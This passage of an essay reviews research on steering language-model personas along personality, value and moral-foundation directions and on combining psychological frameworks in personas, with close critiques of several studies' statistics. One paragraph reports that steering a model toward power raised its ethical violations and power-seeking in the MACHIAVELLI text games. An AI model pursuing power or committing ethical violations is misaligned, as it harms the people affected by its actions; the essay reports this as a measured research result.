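Cintas and colleagues measured correlations without altering any activations. The 2026 experiment did alter activations, by swapping the directions for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and the two directions turned out to be interchangeable. That would make sense if both mostly encoded moral argument in general.

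### Big Five directions and changes of wording

Contrasting reactions to the same situation can reduce the influence of wording. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this in *From Representations to Behaviors* with an 8-billion-parameter model and 500 pairs of high-trait and low-trait reactions for each of the Big Five. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active far more often for one kind of reaction, then rewrote all the pairs with different vocabulary and grammar.

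The conscientiousness feature was active for 347 of the 500 high-trait reactions and 31 of the low-trait ones. After the reactions were reworded, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature didn't depend on particular words. The results for other traits were weaker. The gap between the high-trait and low-trait counts fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness. The minimum gap for counting a feature was 80. Because the rewording preserved the meaning, a feature could pass this test by representing the topic of diligence rather than the trait.

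Zhang and colleagues next steered the model with these features while it gave advice on realistic situations. The table shows how often the model chose an option that matched the high end of the trait, with a persona prompt for comparison.

| Trait | Unchanged model | Feature added | Feature subtracted | Prompt for high trait | Prompt for low trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% | 63% | 76% | 61% |
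| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% | 83% | 86% | 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% | 40% | 57% | 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% | 52% | 62% | 40% |

All five features shifted the model's choices in the expected directions, though the shift for openness was very small. The standard method, which finds a direction by subtracting averages, did much worse in this model. For extraversion, both adding and subtracting the direction made the model choose fewer extraverted options. For neuroticism, at most 28% of the answers were usable. A direction can distinguish texts well even if the model doesn't use it to make decisions.

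The features also changed the model's performance on tests of social skills. Conscientiousness improved teamwork and the handling of responsibilities, while neuroticism made the model worse at following rules and managing goals. This is useful evidence that the effects carry over to other tasks, because the model was no longer choosing between options written to represent the trait. Zhang and colleagues say the pattern of gains and losses matches research on people. But neuroticism also improved the model's "capacity for social warmth", which is not an obvious strength of neurotic people. With many skills and a large body of research to compare them with, some matches are easy to find afterwards, so predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

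Steering can also lose its effect when a persona prompt is present. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and found directions in its activations that tracked the scores. The directions separated trait adjectives well. Adding the extraversion direction changed which five of ten statements the model picked to describe itself, although half of the ten came from the same questionnaire. When the prompt described an extravert, steering had no visible effect. Steering also barely changed answers to open-ended questions.

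The prompt may work through activations that these directions don't change. It may also have a stronger effect, since Frising and Balcells could not steer harder without turning the text into gibberish. In either case, finding a trait direction does not show that the direction explains how a prompted persona behaves.

### Are the trait directions independent?

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, found that trait directions were nearly at right angles, so steering one trait should have little effect on the others. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found substantial overlap. Agreeableness and neuroticism, for example, scored −0.55 on a scale where 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Independent traits are convenient for a designer, but they are not obviously more realistic, because people's traits are partly correlated.

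The choice of framework may explain some of the disagreement. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports nearly independent directions for the Big Five in three model families, but correlated directions for an improvised list of traits. Removing the overlap hardly changed behaviour in that paper, but it made steering much weaker in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, perhaps because the directions there overlapped more.

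Straight lines may also be too simple a way to describe how personas relate to each other in a model's activations. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats personas as points on a curved surface and finds that distance along the surface is a better predictor of similar behaviour than straight-line distance.

### Schwartz's circle inside the model

The questionnaire answers of value personas roughly reproduce Schwartz's circle, which is a reason to look for the same arrangement in activations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) collected two sets of model replies to 26,334 requests that people had made to chatbots. The model received no value prompt for the first set and was told to prioritise a particular value for the second. Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, which gave two activation directions per value, one for the model's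 own expression of it and one for prompted expression.

The two directions partly overlapped. For each value, the researchers calculated a shared axis, which lies halfway between the two directions if they are equally long, and a difference axis at right angles to it. They then found the dimensions along which the ten shared axes differed most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variation, and related values lay near each other, roughly as Schwartz predicts. The difference axes did not show this structure.

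A flat map captures most of the variation (72.5%), but the values on it need not form a circle. Han and colleagues tested whether they do by fitting the map to Schwartz's circle and comparing the fit with that of random directions. A perfect fit scores 1. Yehudai and colleagues used a similar method to fit their map of questionnaire answers to the human one.

| Model | Four groups of values | Random directions | Ten separate values | Random directions |
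|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Han and colleagues call the fit to the circle strong for the four groups and better than chance for the ten values. They base the second claim mainly on a comparison with shuffled labels, which scored about 0.17. But in two of the three models, random directions fitted the circle about as well as the real ones. The evidence for the circle is therefore modest, and most of it comes from a single model.

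When Han and colleagues subtracted the model's own direction for each value from the prompted one, the ten differences pointed in fairly similar directions, which plausibly explains why they form no circle. The researchers suggest that prompting adds a general tendency to follow instructions. Further tests gave this idea mixed support. Steering with this shared direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at translating with a requested grammatical gender from 40% to 45%, but it halved Llama's accuracy on simple instructions about format and keywords.

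Prompted values also seem to depend more on vocabulary than values the model expresses on its own. The part of the achievement direction found only with prompting made the word "achievement" and its Russian and Chinese equivalents more likely. Prompting-specific neurons (individual network units) for security responded to words like "danger" and "threat". Some neurons specific to the model's own expression of achievement responded to personal projects and setbacks, even when the text did not name the value. This is fairly direct evidence that value prompts work partly through surface cues, though the translations show that the cue is a concept and not just an English word.

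Steering with either direction raised scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. On its six-point scale, the average increase in English was 1.9 points for the model's own directions and 2.4 for the prompted ones. These increases are probably slightly inflated, because Han and colleagues had used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of the intervention.

In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that score players' ethical violations and pursuit of power, steering the model towards power raised both scores, while steering it towards benevolence lowered both. Schwartz's theory predicts that a benevolence direction will reduce the pursuit of power, and here the effect appeared in the actions the model chose.

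### Directions for moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five moral foundations in the activations of 14 models. They derived directions from about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play, and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

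The directions worked even in models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The effects on real posts were small, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable. Even at the best layer, a post about authority typically scored higher than a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Steering had a much clearer effect. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score on a moral foundations questionnaire rose or fell steadily with the strength of the steering. Steering with ten sparse features instead of the whole direction usually worked at least as well. But some of the features linked to authority have little to do with respecting it. One responds to job titles like "assistant professor" and another to company organisation charts.

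Questionnaires are also a weak way to measure the effect of an intervention. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) finds that differences between 56 models' Big Five answers come mainly from response bias, such as a general tendency to agree, while differences between people's answers come mainly from the traits. Steering a model along a direction that makes it agree with everything could therefore raise its score for care without changing its moral concerns.

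Yu and colleagues' test with Schwartz's values is better protected against this, because the care direction should raise scores for benevolence and universalism but lower them for tradition and conformity. The test also included two broader groups of values, and 76% of the 84 results had the predicted sign. The results aren't independent, since the broader groups include the same values, but in eight of the 14 models every result had the predicted sign.

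The care direction should also have made models describe themselves as less conservative, but only four did. Four hardly changed, and six described themselves as more conservative. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that later training discourages models from stating political views. But four of those six models had not had that training.

### From structure to motive

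Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are not merely mimicking moral language, but their finding that the structure comes from predicting text could equally support the opposite view. To predict text well, a model has to learn that someone who has been boasting about status is less likely to write next about helping a neighbour. Enough knowledge of this kind could place power and benevolence on opposite sides of a circle without making either one of the model's goals.

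The structure may also depend on how researchers measure it. *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) examined correlations among GPT-4o's answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, which it completed as American and Chinese-American personas. The study looked at answers rather than activations, but the problem is similar. Randomising the order of the questions reduced the performance of the trait averages by 21%, while mismatched orders reduced that of the correlation patterns by 42%. When the personas answered in the same order, the performance of the patterns recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the averages. A persona's goals should not depend on the order of the questions, and Yuan concludes that the patterns contain real information about the persona but are not intrinsic to it.

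*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a persona is a stable region of activation space that corresponds to a coherent set of dispositions. Such a region is closer to a motivational structure than a single direction is. However, only the model's behaviour can show whether those dispositions are coherent.

Interventions on activations provide behavioural evidence, but they show only that a direction influences the output. If adding a benevolence direction makes a model choose kind actions, the direction could be promoting actions that help the people affected, or only text that sounds kind. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the model on choices where the kind-sounding option is harmful.

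Suppose the manager has to send a dismissed employee either a warm letter or a blunt one. In one version of the case, both contain the same information and the warm one is easier on him. In the other, the warm letter leaves out the deadline for claiming severance pay, so he would lose the money. With invented numbers, adding the direction might change her probability of choosing the warm letter like this:

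| What the direction represents | Warm letter helps him | Warm letter harms him | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind wording | +20 points | +20 points | 0 |
| Concern for his welfare | +20 points | −20 points | 40 |

A large difference would show that the direction makes the choice depend on consequences. To be evidence of a stable goal, the same direction would also have to work after rewording and trade off against power, without researchers readjusting it each time. If someone blocked her letter, the manager should look for another way to tell him about the deadline.

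Researchers should also try removing the direction while the model plays a manager whose prompt describes her as benevolent. If she could no longer tell which letter would harm the employee, the direction may only have carried knowledge about his welfare. If she could still tell but was more willing to send the harmful letter, that would be much better evidence that the direction affected how much his welfare mattered to her choices.

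The MACHIAVELLI results come closest to this kind of evidence. But the wording of the options could still explain the effect, because actions that gain power in such games often sound like power-seeking.

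## Does combining frameworks make personas more realistic?

There is little evidence so far that combining frameworks makes personas more realistic. Research on people gives good reasons to describe someone with several theories at once, because traits, values and moral views only partly overlap. But when researchers have added theories or attributes to a persona, its accuracy has mostly stayed the same or fallen. Most of these tests added invented details rather than new facts about the person, so combinations that add such facts could still work.

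### Why several descriptions might help

The psychologist Dan McAdams argued in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?* (1995) that personality has three levels. The first is traits such as the Big Five, which cover what a stranger might notice. The second is goals, values and ways of coping, which depend more on someone's age, job and relationships. The third is the life story, people's account of how they became who they are. Two equally conscientious managers may have different goals. Even if both want security, one may want it because she grew up poor and the other because she once lost a company.

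Combining frameworks helps only if each one adds information. Roccas and colleagues (2002) compared the Big Five with Schwartz's values in Israeli students. Agreeable students tended to value benevolence and tradition, while those high in openness tended to value self-direction and universalism. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi (2015) pooled 60 studies of this kind. They found correlations of about 0.6 between agreeableness and benevolence and about 0.5 between openness and self-direction, but most others were much smaller. Traits and values are clearly related, but each leaves much of the other unexplained.

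The links with moral judgement can be weaker still. Crone and Laham (2015) asked 307 people how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save several, and compared their answers with their scores on the five moral foundations. According to figures reproduced by Garzon-Vico and colleagues, the correlation was −0.21 for care, −0.16 for purity and between −0.09 and 0.04 for the other three.

Loyalty's correlation with accepting the sacrifice was only 0.04, but its weight was 0.21 in a regression that held the other four foundations constant. So among people with the same scores on the other four, the more loyal ones accepted the sacrifice more readily. Loyal people probably also tend to score high on care and purity, which hides the effect in the simple correlation. This is a good argument for using a whole profile, because the same loyalty score can have different implications depending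 on the other scores.

### How much can a second framework add?

Suppose a trait and a value each have a correlation of 0.30 with some choice. Either one alone explains 0.30², or 9%, of the variation in that choice. Together they explain

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with the choice and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other.

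| Correlation between trait and value | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 12% |
| 0.60 | 11% |

A second framework doubles what we can explain if it is unrelated to the first, but adds about two percentage points if the two overlap as much as agreeableness and benevolence do. A third framework that correlated 0.50 with each of the first two would raise the 12% they explain together to only 13.5%.

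Even these gains assume that someone has measured both characteristics in many people and worked out the best weight for each. A language model has to guess the weights. Suppose a prompt adds a characteristic that has nothing to do with the choice or with the first characteristic, and the model gives both equal weight. The correlation with the person's real choice then falls from 0.30 to

$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.21$$

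and the explained variation falls from 9% to 4.5%. A regression would give the irrelevant characteristic a weight near zero, but a persona may act on everything in its prompt. Extra detail can therefore make a persona less accurate even when all of it is true.

### The virtual executives

Garzon-Vico and colleagues suggested combining frameworks at the end of a study that used only one, Moral Foundations Theory. They gathered interviews, news articles and annual-report messages for 25 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. A text-analysis tool scored each document from 0 to 10 on each of the theory's five foundations. The researchers then built four personas of each executive, had every persona answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and compared the answers with the tool's scores. The table shows the correlations.

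| Foundation | Demographics | Executive's own texts | Moral scores | Moral scores and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Purity | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The personas given only moral scores did best on every moral foundation, and adding the executives' own words lowered all five correlations. Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that a theory improves fidelity and that raw text adds noise.

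This test is partly circular, because the researchers marked the answers against scores that were in the best personas' prompts but not in the text-only personas' prompts. The result shows that the model can use a score it has been given, and that it uses the score less when it also has hundreds of pages to search. It doesn't show which persona was most like the executive, because no executive filled in the questionnaire. An interview might well be better evidence of someone's morals than the tool's score. With just 25 executives, only the drop for care looks clearly larger than chance.

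The second part of the study does compare personas with humans. The researchers built personas of 181 executives from moral scores and had them rate six sacrificial dilemmas from 1 (absolutely unacceptable) to 6 (absolutely acceptable). The personas had to rely on a single relevant score for each dilemma in one condition and could use all five scores in the other. The researchers ran each condition five times, and each time used the personas' questionnaire scores to predict their ratings.

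Garzon-Vico and colleagues report that using all the scores together made the results steadier and more human-like. The table compares the regression weights. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a weight across the five runs, so a lower spread means a steadier result.

| Foundation | Spread, one score at a time | Spread, all scores | Average weight, all scores | Weight in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
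| Care | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Fairness | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Authority | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

Using all the scores gave steadier weights for care, fairness and purity, but less steady ones for loyalty and authority. More importantly, the steadier weights were close to zero. The correlation between care and accepting the sacrifice was also about zero, compared with −0.21 in people, a statistically significant difference.

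In this condition, the five foundations together explained between 0.3% and 1.5% of the variation in the personas' ratings. Garzon-Vico and colleagues call this comparable to human data, but the human weights and correlations they reproduce imply about 9%. Five columns of random numbers would explain 2.8% on average in a sample of 181, so there is no sign that the moral profiles affected how the personas rated the dilemmas.

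The researchers suggest that the weak effects are realistic, because executives tend to reason in a calculating way. That might explain why executives accept more sacrifices overall, but not why the more caring executives gave much the same ratings as the less caring ones.

The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because the published instructions for the dilemmas include a complete set of sample answers, which average 3.17. The personas averaged 2.99, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so many of them may have stayed close to the sample answers. In that case, we can learn little from the study about whether a combined profile could have worked.

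Both parts of the study also combined scores within a single theory, so they don't test whether moral scores work better alongside traits or values.

### Merging theories about one person

For the 100 people in the PB&J study who had explained some of their own opinions, Joshi and colleagues also tried merging different theories by putting several kinds of reasons invented by GPT-4 into each persona.

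| Merged reasons | Correct predictions | Best single kind in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Primal world beliefs and Schwartz's values | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| Life experiences and Big Five | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| All kinds, one after another | 41.4% | 46.7% |
| All kinds, condensed into one reason | 44.3% | 46.7% |

Both pairs did slightly worse than either of their parts, but these differences could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about one point. The gap of more than five points between all the reasons together and world beliefs alone is less likely to be chance. All four merged personas still did better than the persona with no reasons, which scored 39.4%.

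The third row comes closest to a persona that joins traits, values, world beliefs and a life story. But it differs from McAdams's three levels because GPT-4 invented every reason from the same facts, so a second theory only explained the same opinion in other words.

The explanations could also compete with each other. GPT-4 attributed the man's dissatisfaction with his job to thwarted ambition when it used Schwartz's values, to paperwork that kept him from meaningful contact with people when it used life experiences, and to a monotonous routine when it used world beliefs. Each explanation is believable, but he would probably want a different new job under each one.

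Joshi and colleagues suggest that the full set was too noisy for the model to pick out the useful reasons. To fix this, they had another model condense the reasons for each opinion into one. If the reasons diverged, that model could choose one perspective or keep several. This recovered about three points, which suggests that part of the problem was having no way to settle disagreements between theories.

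Adding real information about people seems to work better. Garzon-Vico and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2024), who predicted people's survey answers more accurately by giving models their full interview transcripts along with their demographic details. Venkit and colleagues also found gains from adding measured traits and life accounts.

### Does more detail help?

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, added attributes to personas one at a time. They asked each persona the same questions about its preferences, averaged the model's final-layer activations over its answers, and measured how far apart these averages were. The distances shrank with almost every added attribute, so by this measure more detail usually made the personas less distinct.

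| Attributes in the persona | Qwen 72B, base | Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.2 90B, base | Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.1 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
| Adding education | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Adding decision style | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Adding background | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this "persona manifold collapse" and consider it a basic limit on personas. The length of the description doesn't seem to be the cause, since describing the same attributes in anything from 12 to 2,050 tokens had no consistent effect on the distances.

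I doubt that shorter distances mean less realistic personas. If a model forms something like an average of a persona's attributes, each new attribute dilutes the others. With independent, equally important attributes, going from two to five would shrink the distances by

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 37\%$$

without the model ignoring any of them. The base models, which had no training to follow instructions, shrank by 23% to 35%, so dilution could explain all of that. The tuned models shrank by 54% to 59%, which is more than dilution predicts. But the tuned models began with much larger distances and ended up about where the base models did. Personas defined only by age and gender may simply start out as caricatures, like the demographic personas in the study by Venkit and colleagues.

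The researchers also had personas predict whether marketing emails and companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. For emails, personas with only an age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles written by GPT-5.2. For posts, the simple personas were right 61% to 62% of the time and the detailed ones 47% to 54%.

This comparison changes both how detailed the personas are and the range of people they cover. A crowd of men and women of all ages roughly resembles the real audience for a post, whereas a customer profile describes only the buyer a company hopes for. The simple personas may have done better because they covered more kinds of people. A fairer test would add true details about each member of the same crowd.

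Which attributes are combined may matter more than how many. In one of the smaller models, education and gender worked well together for political opinions, while political orientation and income worked badly. The best and worst combinations differed between models and tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues identified these combinations by searching many, so some probably did well by luck, and the results need testing on new data.

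### When the details are real

For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. Six models then predicted each person's second opinion from the first one, the comments, and a persona with that person's demographics and Big Five scores.

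For three of the models, the researchers also removed parts of the persona. Every version kept the person's first opinion and familiarity with the topic. The table shows the average difference between the real and predicted opinions, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the persona included | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and Big Five | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
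| Big Five only | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Demographics only | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Adding traits to demographics had no consistent effect on the average differences in the table. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so traits could have made predictions for individuals better or worse without changing it. With the complete persona, for example, GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points, the second largest of the six models.

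The Big Five traits hardly predicted how people changed their minds, which is a better reason not to expect much from them. In the human data, no trait passed the threshold that Pohl and colleagues set for a meaningful effect. The personality test had only ten items, so it could have missed a weak effect, but a trait that makes little difference in people can't make a persona much more realistic.

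Combining frameworks can also make personas less realistic if it adds an irrelevant trait. Agreeableness affected the changes of opinion that Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B predicted, although it had no clear effect on the people they were simulating.

For this task, asking people directly for their first opinion was more useful than a personality profile. When the models had to guess that opinion from demographics, traits and familiarity with the topic, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their predictions of the second opinion were then significantly biased as well.

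In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on conversations in which simulated users give an agent incomplete requests and correct its mistakes. Each user combined an occupation, a personality type, a level of technical skill, areas of knowledge and a "connected memory", a set of facts about their situation that they could reveal gradually.

An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.2% before this training and 80.3% after it. The trained agent scored 78.9% without connected memory in the simulated users, and 78.2% without their flaws and traits. Both parts may help, but these drops of 1.4 and 2.1 points could be chance, because the overall gain of 4.1 points had a margin of error of more than two points.

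These scores also measure how well the agent learned, not how closely the simulated users resembled people. An unusually forgetful or stubborn simulated user might be excellent for training. Lv and colleagues took the personality types from the Myers-Briggs system because models respond to it reliably, and they don't claim that it captures real personality.

### One person in different situations

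All these profiles are fixed, although people behave differently in different situations. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* tries to measure how much this matters. It takes 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three from each person in different communities, and has GPT-4o estimate 26 characteristics from each post, including the Big Five and Schwartz's values. It then calculates the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people:

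$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{trait})}{\text{Var}(\text{trait}) + \text{Var}(\text{state}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Only about 27% of the variation was stable. The paper attributes the remaining 73% or so to state, meaning how someone's expressed personality changes with the situation, and concludes that personas with fixed traits miss most of the variation.

But the formula combines state and measurement error, and there was probably a lot of error. The typical post had 186 words, which is very little evidence of how much someone values tradition. The study extracted features from each post twice, once with word lists and once with a language model, and the two scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06.

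The paper's main reply is that the two methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a post's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71. This figure may be misleading because the formula appears to use raw scores from questionnaires with different ranges, such as 1 to 5 and −1 to 7. Almost everyone would then score higher on some scales than on others, so even the profiles of unrelated posts could look similar. Comparing each profile with one from a stranger's post would show how much of the 0.71 is real agreement.

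*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* also reports that the stable share was nearly the same for all 26 characteristics, and argues that noise would have made it vary more. But the shares would also be similar if every score contained a similar amount of noise.

The virtual executives show the same pattern. Their typical loyalty scores ranged only from 6.16 to 6.87, while the scores of individual documents for one executive ranged from 2.25 to 8.21. He may have sounded more loyal in some settings than in others, or the tool may score single documents erratically. Either way, a persona built from his average loses most of the variation.

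A fixed profile can still be useful for predicting what someone does on average. If the stable share of a single post is 27%, the stable share of an average over *k* posts is

$$\frac{0.27\,k}{1 + 0.27\,(k-1)}$$

which is 79% for ten posts. So even a perfect trait profile would say little about how someone comes across tonight, but a lot about how they come across over a month. A researcher who wants to simulate a single decision needs to know about the situation. One who wants the average behaviour of a thousand customers may not.

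A fixed persona can capture how a person's behaviour varies across contexts if they reliably react in the same way to the same kind of situation. The description doesn't have to produce the same behaviour everywhere, because it can include conditions, such as "patient with new staff, blunt with investors". Adding these conditions makes the profile longer.

The stronger argument needs evidence that people's reactions are themselves unstable, or too numerous to write down. The Reddit data can't provide it, because each person's three posts come from three different communities. We would need to observe the same people several times in each kind of situation.

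### When parts of the profile disagree

Suppose the manager's persona combines all three frameworks. She is very agreeable, values achievement above all else, and believes that promises are binding. She has told an employee that his job is safe, but dismissing him would now win her a promotion. Her agreeableness makes her reluctant to give him the news, her ambition gives her a reason to dismiss him, and her principles forbid it. The prompt contains plenty of information about her but doesn't determine what she does.

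The model will still choose, and it may follow the most strongly worded part of the prompt. When Kim and colleagues gave models five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated. The manager's decision could then depend on whether the writer called her "very" or "extremely" ambitious rather than on the theories.

A combined profile therefore needs a rule for conflicts between the frameworks. For example, she could use her principles to rule out some options and her values to choose among the rest, while her traits determine how she carries out the decision. Under this rule, she would keep her promise, look for another route to promotion, and be kind to the employee throughout.

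Many people don't follow this order, even though it neatly uses each theory for what it does best. Some ambitious managers would break the promise and feel bad about it. For a persona of a real person, the rule should come from choices that person made when their traits, values and principles conflicted. Regression weights like those from Crone and Laham's participants are a starting point, but they describe the average person. Giving every persona the same weights would remove one way people differ.

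Combinations of attributes that seem implausible are a different problem from conflicts between parts of a profile. Lv and colleagues use compatibility rules to avoid such combinations, so that a user with no technical skill never has a highly technical job. In one of their examples, mismatched attributes made a simulated user behave inconsistently within a conversation.

Rules that forbid mismatched traits and values could easily go too far. Assuming normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.6 means that about 70% of people with above-average agreeableness also value benevolence more than average. Drawing the two scores independently would give 50%, while forbidding the mismatch would give 100% and exclude the 30% of agreeable people who don't fit the pattern. Copying complete profiles from survey respondents is safer, because unusual combinations then appear as often as they do in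 life.

Researchers can test a conflict rule by changing only the rule and keeping the manager's traits, values and principles the same. She should keep the promise if her principles come first and dismiss the man if her ambition does. A harder test is to find managers with similar profiles, ask whether they would break the promise, and see whether rules based on their earlier choices predict their answers better than the profiles alone.
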